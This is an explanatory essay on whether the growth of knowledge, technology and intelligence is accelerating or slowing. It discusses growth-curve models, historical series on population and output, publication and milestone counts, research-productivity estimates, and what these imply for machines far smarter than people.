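# Is the growth of knowledge and intelligence slowing or speeding up, and what does that imply for machines far smarter than people?

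## What is being measured when progress is said to slow or speed up

Economists, historians and students of science have long tried to measure how fast knowledge and technology grow. Since the mid-twentieth century, this question has also informed forecasts about machines. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which machines that design better machines far surpass human intellect. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later proposed a "law of accelerating returns", under which technology improves ever faster because each generation of tools helps to build the next. Other writers see progress slowing. Some economists find that discoveries take more research effort every decade. The science journalist John Horgan has argued since the 1990s that scientists have already found most of the great truths about nature, and he returned to the subject in Scientific American's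 *Is Science Hitting a Wall?*.

The two sides often have different quantities in mind. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings of "singularity", the futurists' word for a technological transition that would upend human affairs. One is the point at which the rate of progress becomes infinite, and another is the point at which growth stops accelerating and begins to slow.

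### Four questions

Someone who says that progress is slowing may be answering any of four questions. Are knowledge and technology still growing? Is their growth rate changing? Does a unit of effort, such as a year of one researcher's work, yield less than it used to? Is there a point after which nothing important remains to be found? The essay *science is getting harder* separates the second question from the third. It says it is ambiguous whether technological progress is slowing, but argues that keeping up the pace takes more and more work.

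Whether progress appears to be speeding up or slowing down can depend on how it is measured. Suppose a field improves some measure of performance by 10% a year for 30 years, while its workforce grows from 100 researchers to 800. Performance starts at 100 points, rises by 10 points in the first year and by about 159 in the thirtieth, when it reaches about 1,745. The yearly gain in points has grown about sixteenfold, so progress has accelerated by that measure, while the percentage growth rate has not changed. Research productivity, which is the rate of progress in a field divided by the research effort spent on it, has fallen eightfold, because it now takes 800 researchers to produce the 10% annual growth that 100 used to produce. All three descriptions are correct, but none of them shows whether there is a limit to how far the field can progress.

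The example is also awkward because the gain in points per researcher rose from 0.1 in the first year to about 0.2 in the thirtieth. By that measure, researchers became about twice as productive.

Which figure to believe depends on what counts as one idea. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) define an idea as an improvement that raises output by a given percentage, whatever the level already reached. There is a good case for this, since a trick that cuts an engine's fuel use by 5% does so in both a crude engine and a refined one. But the choice is a convention, as Bloom and colleagues admit; they suggest that a more accurate title would be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a brief comment on their paper, asks why exponential growth should be the benchmark. This objection weakens the claim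 that ideas are getting "harder" to find, but not the practical finding that holding a steady percentage rate of growth has taken more and more people.

Falling research productivity is also not the same as stagnation, as *Draft for comment*, an essay on the same paper, argues at length. In the invented field, growth never slowed, because the workforce kept expanding. Suppose the workforce then stays at 800. If research productivity keeps halving every ten years, growth drops to 5% a year after a decade and 2.5% after two, but performance still rises throughout. If research productivity stops falling, growth stays at 10%. This milder outcome is plausible, since Bloom and colleagues suggest that research productivity in semiconductors may have dropped so steeply because research effort was rising so fast.

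### Four shapes of growth

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period, as in 100, 110, 120, 130, so its percentage growth rate falls, here from 10% to 9.1% to 8.3%. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every period, as in 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, so its percentage growth rate and doubling time stay fixed.

Under hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity grows, so each doubling takes less time than the last. A quantity might stand at 1 in year 0, 2 in year 8, 4 in year 12, 8 in year 14 and 16 in year 15, and it would be infinite in year 16. No real quantity becomes infinite, so a hyperbolic curve that fits the past can at most be a good description for a while. Sandberg still thinks such models are worth studying, because other forces may start to matter only near the point where the curve becomes infinite.

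Logistic growth looks exponential at first, then levels off at a ceiling, forming an S-shaped curve. For example, a quantity with a ceiling of 1,000 might be 1, 4, 16, 60, 204, 506, 804 and 943 at two-year intervals.

Growth can appear to slow because it is compared with the wrong curve. Economists usually assume that total factor productivity (TFP), the part of economic output not explained by the amounts of labour and capital, grows exponentially. They use TFP as a rough measure of technology. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) fits an exponential and a straight line to American TFP from 1947 to 1983 and extends both to 2019. Actual TFP fell well short of the exponential, and this shortfall is the productivity slowdown that economists have puzzled over for decades. There was no slowdown relative to the straight line. With TFP set to 1 in 1947, it rose by about 0.025 every year, so its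 growth rate fell from 2.5% at the start to half that after forty years, when the level had doubled, and to about 1% after sixty. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) also favours the straight line for the United States, even when its statistical test starts by treating it as the less likely option.

Linear growth is still growth, but it is slower than compounding would produce. Philippon cannot fit all of history with one line. He needs larger yearly increments from around 1650, 1830 and 1930, so over centuries growth has accelerated in steps. Telling linear from exponential growth takes time even under ideal conditions. Philippon calculates that with a known trend of 2% a year and measurement noise of 1%, it takes about ten years for the two forecasts to differ by two standard deviations.

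The logistic curve is harder to distinguish from an exponential, because its early part is very nearly one. In its standard form, the yearly increase equals k × y × (1 − y/L), where y is the level reached, k the initial growth rate and L the ceiling. While y is 1% of L, the term in brackets equals 0.99, and the curve grows almost exactly as it would with no ceiling. The growth rate falls noticeably only when y is a sizeable fraction of L. The table shows three quantities that start at 1 and at first double every year.

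| Year | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | Logistic, ceiling 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.8 | 16 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 | 64 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 250 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 929 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 2,906 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 943 | 6,210 |

In year 4 the three differ by less than 2%, which is smaller than the error in most measures of technology. By year 14 the largest is seventeen times the smallest.

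Better measurement does not always show where growth will level off. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) describes an S-curve that grows as a pure exponential until it is halfway to its ceiling and only then starts to slow. Data from the first half, however precise, contain no information about the ceiling's height. Forecasters who fit an S-curve to early data tend to put the turning point too close to the present. In 1956 the geophysicist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and later forecasters kept predicting an imminent peak while production continued to rise. The survey *Forecasting* (2020) describes the same bias in the fitting itself, where the curve flattens as early and as low as the procedure allows.

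METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, gives each model a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, here 50%. METR concluded that horizons had grown exponentially since 2019, doubling about every seven months. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to 15 of METR's models and put the turning point in June 2025, five months before the release of the newest model in their data. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its turning point, so on this fit horizons could never exceed about twice their mid-2025 level. Such fits tend to put the turning point near the end of the data, as this one did. Ge and colleagues did not offer the curve as a forecast, and they wrote that data alone cannot rule out either an exponential or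 a logistic curve. METR's chart has since gained further models, up to Anthropic's Claude Mythos in May 2026, and according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) it still shows an exponential increase. This is evidence against a plateau in 2025 or 2026, but very weak evidence against a later one.

Ge and colleagues' second idea, that several S-curves can combine to imitate an exponential, is more useful than their fitted date. They treat an AI model's ability as the product of two technologies, the underlying language model and its training in step-by-step reasoning. When the first levels off, rapid gains in the second can hide the plateau. Growth then lasts only as long as new technologies replace exhausted ones. Kurzweil gives nearly the same account, except that he expects the replacements to keep coming. Fitting a curve to past data cannot settle which of them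 is right.

### Whose intelligence, and how wide a margin

Intelligence is distinct from knowledge and technology, and the word has three senses in this debate. It can mean what one person can work out, what a society can do with its accumulated tools, books and division of labour, or the range of tasks a computer system can do and how well it does them. *Draft for comment* quotes the economist Paul Romer, who assumed that an engineer today has the same human capital as an engineer of a century ago, but gets more done by drawing on a hundred years of solved design problems. On that assumption, individual ability stayed level while the ability of society rose a great deal.

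There is no agreed unit of intelligence by which one mind could be measured as twice another. Anyone who claims that a machine is smarter than people by a "wide margin" therefore has to specify on which tasks it wins, against whom, and how quickly. Programs surpassed the best human players of chess and Go without being able to do much else. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, defines two much more demanding levels. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) matches the median person on most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence exceeds large groups of experts on virtually all of them. The report's rough test for superintelligence is that it would reliably do better than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years, and would take perhaps a tenth of the time.

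The imaginary experts have only the technology of 2010. Without a cut-off date, the human standard would keep rising as people's tools improved, and the experts could in principle build a superintelligence first and let it solve the problem. "Superintelligence" here means a system that far exceeds people, including large groups of experts, across almost all cognitive tasks.

The two markers are far apart. A system as good as a human expert in every field would already be unlike any person who has lived, yet Genewein and colleagues still place it below superintelligence. They allow a superintelligence to consist of millions of copies working in parallel, so a machine could pass the higher marker largely through numbers and speed, without thinking thoughts that no person could follow.

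### Two opposed inferences

We can't conclude from the rate of progress alone whether machines will far surpass people. We have to test against the evidence both the argument that they will because progress is accelerating and the argument that they won't because it is slowing.

The inputs to AI can grow exponentially while its ability grows only steadily. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, grows about tenfold a year. If each further step in ability needs ten times as much effective compute as the step before, ability rises by one step a year, in a straight line. Someone who infers from acceleration that machines will surpass people by a wide margin must also assume that the acceleration carries over from inputs to abilities, that it lasts long enough, and that any ceiling on ability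 lies well above what people and their improving tools can do.

A slowdown is no more conclusive, because machines could pass people without any acceleration, which Sandberg calls a "linear takeover". If human ability stays at 100 and machine ability starts at 20 and gains 5 a year, the machines draw level in year 16 and reach double the human score in year 36. Even if machine progress slows, it can level off far above human ability. Anyone who argues from a slowdown in human research also has to show that its causes would hold back machines. The growing difficulty of the problems might, but the many years of study a person needs to reach the frontier of a field might not, since a trained program can be copied. Even if science ran out of fundamental truths to find, that would not settle how much faster or better than people a machine could use them.

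Forces that speed up progress and forces that slow it may well operate together, as Genewein and colleagues stress, and the result then depends on the difference between them. If research effort grows by 12% a year and research productivity falls by 10% a year, a field's growth rate rises slowly. If effort instead grows by 10% and productivity falls by 12%, the growth rate halves in about 21 years. That difference is hard to measure reliably in the early years.

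## Long historical series: population, output, publications and lists of inventions

Decades of data seldom show which way that balance is tipping, so some researchers have turned to millennia. The longest series count people. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, gathered 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958 and fitted one formula to them:

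N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t the year, and the curve is hyperbolic. Because the exponent is almost exactly 1, the population doubles whenever the time left before late 2026 halves, and it becomes infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The formula typically differed from the population estimates by about 7%, and von Foerster's team gave the date a margin of error of five and a half years. They estimated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years by the same method, and Napoleon to within 30. Von Foerster did not expect the population to become infinite, and according to TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*, he used the equation to get attention.

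The observed populations up to 1990 in the table below come from Kremer (1993), *Population Growth and Technological Change*. Those for 2000 and 2020 are rounded United Nations estimates. The growth columns give the average yearly rate until the next date in the table.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Observed (billions) | Growth, formula | Growth, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
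| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 6.8% | 1.2% |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 | – | – |

World population stayed above the formula's prediction for more than thirty years. Stuart Umpleby reported in *Science* in 1987 that it was still higher than predicted, and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found the same for 1994. By 1998, the formula gave 6.4 billion people, while DeLong (1998) put the population at 6 billion. The growth rate matched the formula in the 1970s and fell clearly below it in the 1980s, but the total stayed above the curve because it was already well ahead. Anyone who watched only the total would have noticed the change some fifteen years late. For October 2026, the formula gives well over a trillion people.

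The original margin of five and a half years was also too narrow. According to *End of the world in 2026?*, a date of about 2100 with an exponent of 1.17 still gives a reasonably good fit.

### More people, more ideas, more people

The economist Kremer offered a reason why the curve fit for two thousand years before it failed, though the fit might be a coincidence. Only one farmer at a time can use a plough, but any number of people can use the idea of a plough, and the idea takes the same effort to invent however many people use it. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something useful, twice as many people produce twice as many inventions, and everyone benefits from all of them.

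In Kremer's simplest model, technology grows at a percentage rate of g × p, where p is the population and g is inventiveness per person. The model's second half comes from the economist Thomas Malthus. Land is fixed, so each extra person adds less food than the one before. When better technology lifts income above subsistence, the population grows until income falls back to that level, so in the long run technology increases the population but not income per person. Together, the two halves make the population's percentage growth rate proportional to its size, which produces von Foerster's hyperbola.

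Kremer tested this on population estimates from one million BC to 1990. In his basic regression, every billion people add about half a percentage point to yearly growth. That predicts growth of 0.09% in the year 1 (when there were about 170 million people), 0.47% in 1800 and 1.6% in 1960. The growth rates in his table for those years are 0.06%, 0.58% and 2.0%. The regression explains 92% of the variation in growth rates, but this is less impressive than it sounds because most of that variation falls in the last two centuries.

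Kremer's other test, which does not depend on modern growth, compares five regions that rising seas cut off from one another when the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC: the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and small Flinders Island. He argues that if population drives invention, the larger regions should have pulled ahead, because they started with more people. By 1500 the Old World had almost 5 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and Australia 0.026. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and the last people on Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier. If technology had nothing to do with initial population, the chance of all five regions ranking in order of size would be 1 in 120.

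This is good evidence that isolation holds small societies back, but only modest evidence for Kremer's equation. The comparison covers just five regions, which also differed in climate and in the plants and animals that people could domesticate. When Kremer fits the equation to the Old World's density, it gives the Americas 0.056 people per square kilometre, about a sixth of his own estimate of the actual density.

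The mechanism can work even if ideas become harder to find. Kremer also considers a case where each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. Research productivity then falls as technology advances, but the population growth rate still rises roughly as the two-thirds power of population, and the population curve still heads toward infinity. Growth can therefore accelerate for thousands of years while research productivity falls, provided that the number of inventors grows fast enough.

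### One smooth curve or a few jumps

Hanson (1998), also an economist, interpreted the same history differently in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*. He took DeLong's estimates of world output, replaced the oldest population figures behind them and extended the series back two million years. He then fitted a few exponentials, each far steeper than the one before. In his preferred version, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, which became dominant around 4900 BC, and will eventually double every 6.3 years under industry. The average error was 1.7%, against 10% for the best hyperbola, which became infinite in 2004. Some of that advantage comes from the several extra adjustable numbers in Hanson's curve.

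Each of Hanson's modes grew roughly 150 to 240 times faster than the last. (For the step into hunting, he compares the hunting mode with the growth of animal brains over the previous half-billion years, which is not a measure of output.) Another step of that size would make the world economy double about every one to two weeks. In another version of the paper, Hanson gives the doubling time in days. His dates for the next step depend on what he assumes stays the same between modes. One assumption gives 2067, 2075 or 2120, while another gives 1976 or 1996 if history repeats either of the last two modes.

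Using data up to 1900 only, a plain sum of four exponentials forecast a 35-fold rise in world output over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold rise. Hanson's preferred version forecast a 22-fold rise, which was too low, but it now overestimates growth. It gives farming and industry equal weight in 2020, which implies that output should now be doubling every 12 or 13 years. The doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years.

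Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, added random shocks to the hyperbolic model of growth. In his version, the growth rate of world output is proportional to output raised to a power B, plus the shocks. Apart from the shocks, growth is exponential if B is zero and hyperbolic if B is above zero. Each shock affects all later growth, so an epidemic that delays an invention shifts the whole path of output after it. Using data from 10,000 BC to 2019, Roodman estimates B at 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%.

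Roodman then simulated thousands of futures. In the median one, output becomes infinite in 2047, and the probability that it never does is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. Other choices of output data move the median to 2041 or 2060, and using population data alone moves it to 2175. He reads the infinity as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest and could either take off or collapse, not as a literal forecast.

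Those odds assume the equation is right, but Roodman's own checks show where it goes wrong. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than the model predicted, and from 1960 growth fell further and further behind its predictions. When he fitted the model to income per person, income in the median run had already exploded by 6600 BC.

If we ignore the shocks, the time left before a curve of this kind becomes infinite is 1 divided by the product of B and the current growth rate. For that to happen in 2047, 28 years after 2019, with B at 0.55, output would have to be growing by about 6.5% a year at the start. It grew by about 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019. With the same B, this shortfall moves the date to about 2068, and the date will keep getting later for as long as growth fails to speed up.

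Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who commented on Roodman's drafts, argues that the ancient data are too poor to distinguish a smooth hyperbola from long stretches of slow, irregular growth broken by a few jumps. He thinks Kremer's regressions show little more than that population grew faster at the end of the period than at the beginning. He also points to archaeological work with radiocarbon dates, which suggests that farming set off separate bursts of growth in different regions.

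The way these series were made supports him. Roodman notes that population historians have largely copied and adjusted one another's figures, and he uses an error range of plus or minus 100% for 10,000 BC and 75% for the year 1. For income, he assumes $400 a year per person in 10,000 BC and earlier, and fills most of the gaps before 1500 by letting income rise and fall with population. The ancient output series is therefore mostly the population series converted to dollars. When Roodman raised and lowered all the early figures, the median date moved only between 2043 and 2050. This shows that a uniform error would barely change that date, but not whether growth was speeding up between the jumps.

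Kremer's own table provides a test of that. His population figures rise from 7 million in 4000 BC to 265 million in AD 1000, nearly fortyfold, so on his simplest model the growth rate should have risen by the same factor. His figures give average growth of 0.07% a year from 4000 to 1000 BC, 0.12% from 1000 BC to AD 1, and 0.04% from AD 1 to 1000. The rate shows no upward trend over those five thousand years, and its average is close to the 0.08% of Hanson's farming mode.

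I would count the flat stretch as evidence that growth comes in jumps if the table were a set of measurements. But Kremer reports that Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who compiled most of it, believed that population surged after great inventions and then levelled off. They may have filled the gaps to match that belief. Kremer thinks this strengthens his case, because his pattern appeared in the data despite what they believed. It is also a reason not to read much into the flat stretch.

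Whether growth follows a smooth curve or jumps between modes matters less than the dispute suggests. *A note on historical economic growth* observes that if industry was a new mode of growth, there could be another, faster one. Roodman adds that a long enough sequence of Hanson's modes would also end in a singularity. The practical difference is that a smooth curve forecasts a date, while the next jump would depend on someone finding its cause, and the historical series contains no information about when that might happen.

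### When higher incomes stopped producing more people

World population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and has since halved. Kremer explains this slowdown better than *End of the world in 2026?*, which faults von Foerster's formula for leaving out finite resources. Populations take time to grow, so once technology improves fast enough, incomes rise before population growth can absorb the gain. At high incomes, people then have fewer children. This is the demographic transition, the shift from many births and early deaths to few births and long lives. Kremer stresses that growth fell below its old trend because people had become richer, not because of war, epidemics or tyranny.

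Population growth has slowed because people are having smaller families. More people still produce more ideas, and more ideas still produce more income, but more income no longer produces more people. Smaller families are evidence only of this break in the feedback loop, whereas hunger would have been evidence of a limit on how many people the earth can feed, and perhaps on growth in general. Some economists expect automation to restore the loop, with machines taking the place of the additional people.

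Output growth has slowed too. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that the world economy grew by about 4.9% a year between 1950 and 1973, well above the recent rate of 3.7%. In the richest countries, income per person has risen by about 2% a year since 1900, and Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* finds no sign that this growth is speeding up and some sign that it is slowing. American income per person has grown at a similar pace, 1.7% a year, since 1820.

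That steadiness is hard to explain. Roodman points out that growth theories produce constant growth only when they assume something else is constant. The best candidate is population growth, but in the United States that fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept rising at much the same pace. A rising share of people working in research can make up for slower population growth, but only while that share can keep rising. So two centuries of steady growth may be a lasting pattern or a long pause in acceleration. In *Modeling the human trajectory*, his plainer account of the work for Coefficient Giving, Roodman points to earlier slowdowns that ended in bursts of innovation such as the Enlightenment, and says it is impossible to be sure whether this one is different.

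### Counting papers

Publication counts seem to measure knowledge directly, rather than by its effects, as population and output do. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price made such counts famous in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). According to Hanson's summary, the number of scientific journals doubled about every 30 years between 1650 and 1750 and about every 15 years after that. Price warned that science could not keep growing at such rates, because there would soon be more scientists than people.

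Lutz Bornmann, Robin Haunschild and Rüdiger Mutz repeated the exercise in 2021 with four large publication databases going back to the beginnings of modern science. They found average growth of 4.1% a year, or a doubling every 17.3 years. A curve with four or five periods of different growth rates fitted the data better than a single exponential, and the breaks between periods coincided with events such as industrialisation and the Second World War. The levelling-off that Price expected has therefore been slow to come.

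At 4.1% a year, the number of papers published annually grows elevenfold in 60 years. Few scientists would say that they learn eleven times as much about nature in a year as their predecessors did in the 1960s. A paper is a unit of work, and the count rises when there are more scientists, when universities reward long publication lists, or when authors split one result into three papers. The count also gives the paper that announced the structure of DNA the same weight as a routine measurement that nobody reads. Databases exaggerate the growth when they cover recent journals better than old ones.

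There were already signs of the difference in Price's figures. Journals doubled every 15 years, the discoveries he classed as important every 20, and the number of American engineers every 10. Over 60 years that is 16 times as many journals and 64 times as many engineers, but only 8 times as many important discoveries. The ratio of engineers to discoveries is only a rough guide, because only the engineer count was limited to the United States. Still, progress grew more slowly when measured by a stricter standard, and the number of people doing the work grew fastest.

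Paper counts therefore measure research effort better than they measure knowledge. They show that research has grown roughly exponentially for more than two centuries, but they show no hyperbolic acceleration. They also would not reveal a slowdown in discovery, because more people could keep writing more papers even if each paper added less to knowledge.

### Counting milestones

The obvious remedy is to count only what matters, as Kurzweil did in support of his law of accelerating returns. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he plotted fifteen lists of turning points in the history of life and technology, from the first cells to the personal computer. Each point showed how long ago an event happened and how long the next one took to follow. With both scales logarithmic, the points fell close to a straight line, and the gaps between events shrank towards zero as the events neared the present.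 He had earlier predicted that the twenty-first century would bring some 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000.

But a list can produce that line whatever the pace of history. Suppose an editor picks three events from the last hundred years, three from between a hundred and a thousand years ago, three from between a thousand and ten thousand, and so on, which is roughly how people remember the past. The gaps then grow tenfold with every tenfold step back in time, and the plot is a straight line. It also converges on the date at which the editor is writing, so an editor with the same habits in 1900 would have found history converging on 1900.

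Kurzweil's best defence is the agreement among fifteen lists by different people, but the compilers all lived at about the same time and saw the same events as recent. Much of the acceleration is surely real, since nobody doubts that more was invented between 1800 and 2000 than in the two centuries after the fall of Rome, but we can't tell how much from these plots.

The physicist Theodore Modis, who had assembled many of the lists that Kurzweil used, drew the opposite conclusion from them. In 2002 he merged them into 28 milestones and assumed that all were equally important, so that shorter gaps meant faster change. Both an exponential and a logistic curve fitted the result. Modis preferred the logistic, which put the fastest change in history at about the end of the twentieth century, followed by a slowdown. His reading is also affected by the editors' bias towards the present, and it has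 a common weakness of S-curve fits, since the turning point again falls at the end of the data. If anything, the two readings discredit the lists, because the lists fit runaway growth and a slowdown about equally well.

Jonathan Huebner, a US Navy physicist, used a much longer list. In 2005 he took more than 7,000 events from a published chronology of science and technology, counted them by decade and divided each count by world population. Innovations per head rose from the end of the Middle Ages, peaked in 1873 and then declined. American patents per head peaked in 1915. Huebner fitted a curve to the decline and concluded that people had already made about 85% of the inventions that would ever be economically worthwhile.

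With thousands of entries, Huebner's result cannot turn on a handful of favourites, but critics raised three problems with it:

- **Selection.** A chronology has a limited number of pages. When inventions multiply, its editors raise the bar, so that the count per decade stays flatter than the truth. Dividing a flat count by a growing population gives a decline automatically.
- **Recency.** Over thousands of years, memory favours recent events. Over decades the bias can run the other way, because it takes time to see which inventions mattered. An editor in 2004 could be confident about the telephone but had to guess about the 1990s. The futurist John Smart added that much innovation now happens inside machines and software, where chroniclers do not notice it.
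- **Dividing by population.** World population quadrupled between the 1870s and 1990. If innovations per head halved over that time, the number of innovations per year still doubled. Many of the added people also lived in countries where few could become inventors, so the ratio fell partly because of where children were born.

I think the last point weakens Huebner's conclusion the most, though it is the least damaging to his data. He measured a crude form of research productivity that counts everyone alive as a researcher. A fall in it would contradict Kremer's assumption that each person's chance of inventing something stays the same, but it would not show that 85% of invention was over. That figure comes from assuming that the falling side of the curve mirrors a known shape, and nobody knows whether it does.

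### What the long series say about the coming decades

In these records, economic growth was less than 0.3% a year for nearly all of history and changed pace at least twice, so growth of 2 or 3% a year is not the natural state of an economy. The records also show that growth does not always accelerate, since it has not done so since the 1960s.

These series are much less useful for estimating the odds of another acceleration, because the answer depends on the model. There have been two great accelerations in about 10,000 years. If they arrive at random in calendar time, the chance of another in the next 50 years is about 1%. Hanson measures time in doublings of world output instead. By his figures, output has doubled some 26 times since hunting began, with two accelerations in that time. At the recent pace, it would double between two and three more times in the next 50 years, which makes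 the chance of another acceleration about 20%. Roodman's equation implies that an explosion this century is close to certain. All three models use much the same history, and two past accelerations are too few to test which model is right.

If steady growth is the most likely future but the hyperbola has even a few percent chance of being roughly right, extreme outcomes deserve more weight than the last 50 years alone would suggest. Deciding how much more requires looking at causes, above all whether machines can make up for the inventors lost to falling birth rates.

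The series also cannot show how much smarter than people machines could become. Roodman estimates that world output grew about 46,000-fold between 10,000 BC and 2019. Human brains stayed much the same over that period, so another rise of that size would not require smarter minds.

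## Research productivity: how much progress each researcher yields

Huebner's figures fell partly because he counted every living person as a possible inventor. Bloom and colleagues counted only the effort that goes into research. They tested an assumption in many economic models, that a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing at a fixed percentage rate. If that were true, permanently doubling the number of researchers would permanently double the growth rate. They rejected the assumption in nearly every field they examined. Their paper became the standard evidence that ideas are getting harder to find when its final version appeared in the *American Economic Review* in 2020.

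### Counting researchers by what they cost

Headcounts of researchers are incomplete, and they leave out the equipment and materials that research also requires. Bloom and colleagues therefore divide spending on research and development (R&D) by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college to get a number of "effective researchers". If those men earn an average of $100,000 a year, a laboratory that spends $10 million that year counts as 100 effective researchers, however it divides the money between people and equipment. Someone who earns half as much as a colleague counts half as much, so if pay tracks ability, hiring less able people adds less to the total.

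Dividing research spending by wages keeps rising salaries from looking like rising effort. The blog Nintil repeated the calculation with consumer prices instead of wages and reached the same conclusion, but this is a weak check because wages usually rise faster than prices, which makes research effort appear to grow even more. In a better check, Bloom and colleagues counted scientists directly at American manufacturing firms and found that research productivity still fell by about 6% a year.

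### Chips, crops, medicine and firms

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, or grows roughly 35% a year. To measure the research behind this pace, Bloom and colleagues added up the relevant R&D of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip equipment. By 2014 the industry employed 18 times as many effective researchers as in 1971. They treat the growth rate as constant over that time, so research productivity fell 18-fold, or 6.8% a year.

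The size of the fall depends on whose research is counted. Counting research across the whole industry gives a fall of between 8-fold and 26-fold, depending on how strict the rules are. Counting only Intel's research gives a 347-fold fall, but Intel did just 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects how small the company was then. Any of these studies could similarly overstate the fall if early research went unrecorded.

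In farming, the measure of progress is yield per acre. According to the magazine Asterisk, average yields of the main American crops rose by a steady 1.5% or so a year between 1969 and 2009, while research effort on better seed rose between 6-fold and 24-fold, depending on the crop, so research productivity fell. If research on pesticides and other crop protection is included, the declines are smaller, and for cotton productivity rose slightly.

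For medicine, Bloom and colleagues compare the estimated years of life gained as fewer people die of a disease with the number of scientific papers or clinical trials about it. For cancer as a whole, research productivity fell by 0.6% a year when they counted papers and by 5.7% when they counted trials, so the size of the fall depends heavily on how effort is measured. Productivity rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s before it fell. Bloom and colleagues suggest that ideas in some fields become easier to find at first and harder later. If so, a field's early years may be a poor guide to its later productivity.

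The evidence from individual companies is weaker, although the declines are dramatic. Among 469 listed American firms with three decades of data, sales growth per effective researcher fell 9-fold, and among 149 firms with four decades, it fell 40-fold. But companies tend to grow fastest when they are young, so a firm's sales growth per researcher would fall as it aged even if good ideas were as easy to find as ever. Sales also change for reasons unrelated to research.

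Research on any one technology may run into diminishing returns, but research productivity across the whole economy could still hold up if new technologies keep replacing exhausted ones, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. Bloom and colleagues tested this by comparing TFP growth with all American spending on what the national accounts call intellectual property, which is mostly R&D but also includes software, books, music and films. They found that new fields did not make up for the decline in old ones. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, research effort rose 23-fold while TFP growth fell by a factor of less than two, so research productivity fell 41-fold, halving about every 13 years.

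Bloom and colleagues acknowledge a gap in their evidence, which is that nearly all the extra researchers might have gone into improving existing products, while the few who look for new kinds of product are as productive as ever. They consider this unlikely because no growth model they know of explains why the number of researchers looking for new kinds of product would stay constant as the economy grows.

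### How much harder each advance makes the next

An idea production function is an equation that gives the growth of technology from research effort and from the level already reached. A general form is:

growth rate of A = θ × S^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, such as transistors per chip or TFP. S is research effort, here the number of effective researchers. θ is a constant that sets the scale.

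The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplication among researchers. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the output of ideas if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is one half, because some researchers make the same discoveries or get in each other's way. Bloom and colleagues set λ at 1 in their main results, partly because there is no consensus on its value. They expect duplication to matter more when research effort doubles within a year than when it grows over decades, which is a reason to be cautious about forecasts in which machines rapidly multiply research effort.

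The exponent β (beta) is the percentage by which research productivity falls when the technology improves by 1%. If β is 0, past progress doesn't affect research productivity, and a constant number of researchers produces exponential growth. If β is above 0, every advance makes the next one harder. Bloom and colleagues estimate β by dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly growth of the technology. For chips, that is 6.8 divided by 35, or about 0.2. The table shows their 2017 estimates and lists each crop twice, first for seed research alone and then with crop protection included.

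| Field | Period | Change in research productivity per year | Years to halve | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 13 | 3.4 |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 10 | 0.2 |
| Corn, seed only | 1969–2009 | −9.9% | 7 | 7.2 |
| Corn, broader | 1969–2009 | −6.2% | 11 | 4.5 |
| Soybeans, seed only | 1969–2009 | −7.3% | 9 | 6.3 |
| Soybeans, broader | 1969–2009 | −4.4% | 16 | 3.8 |
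| Cotton, seed only | 1969–2009 | −3.4% | 21 | 2.5 |
| Cotton, broader | 1969–2009 | +1.3% | – | −0.9 |
| Wheat, seed only | 1969–2009 | −6.1% | 11 | 6.8 |
| Wheat, broader | 1969–2009 | −3.3% | 21 | 3.7 |
| Listed firms, by sales | 3 decades | −11.1% | 6 | 1.1 |
| Listed firms, by market value | 3 decades | −9.2% | 8 | 0.9 |
| Listed firms, by employment | 3 decades | −14.5% | 5 | 1.8 |
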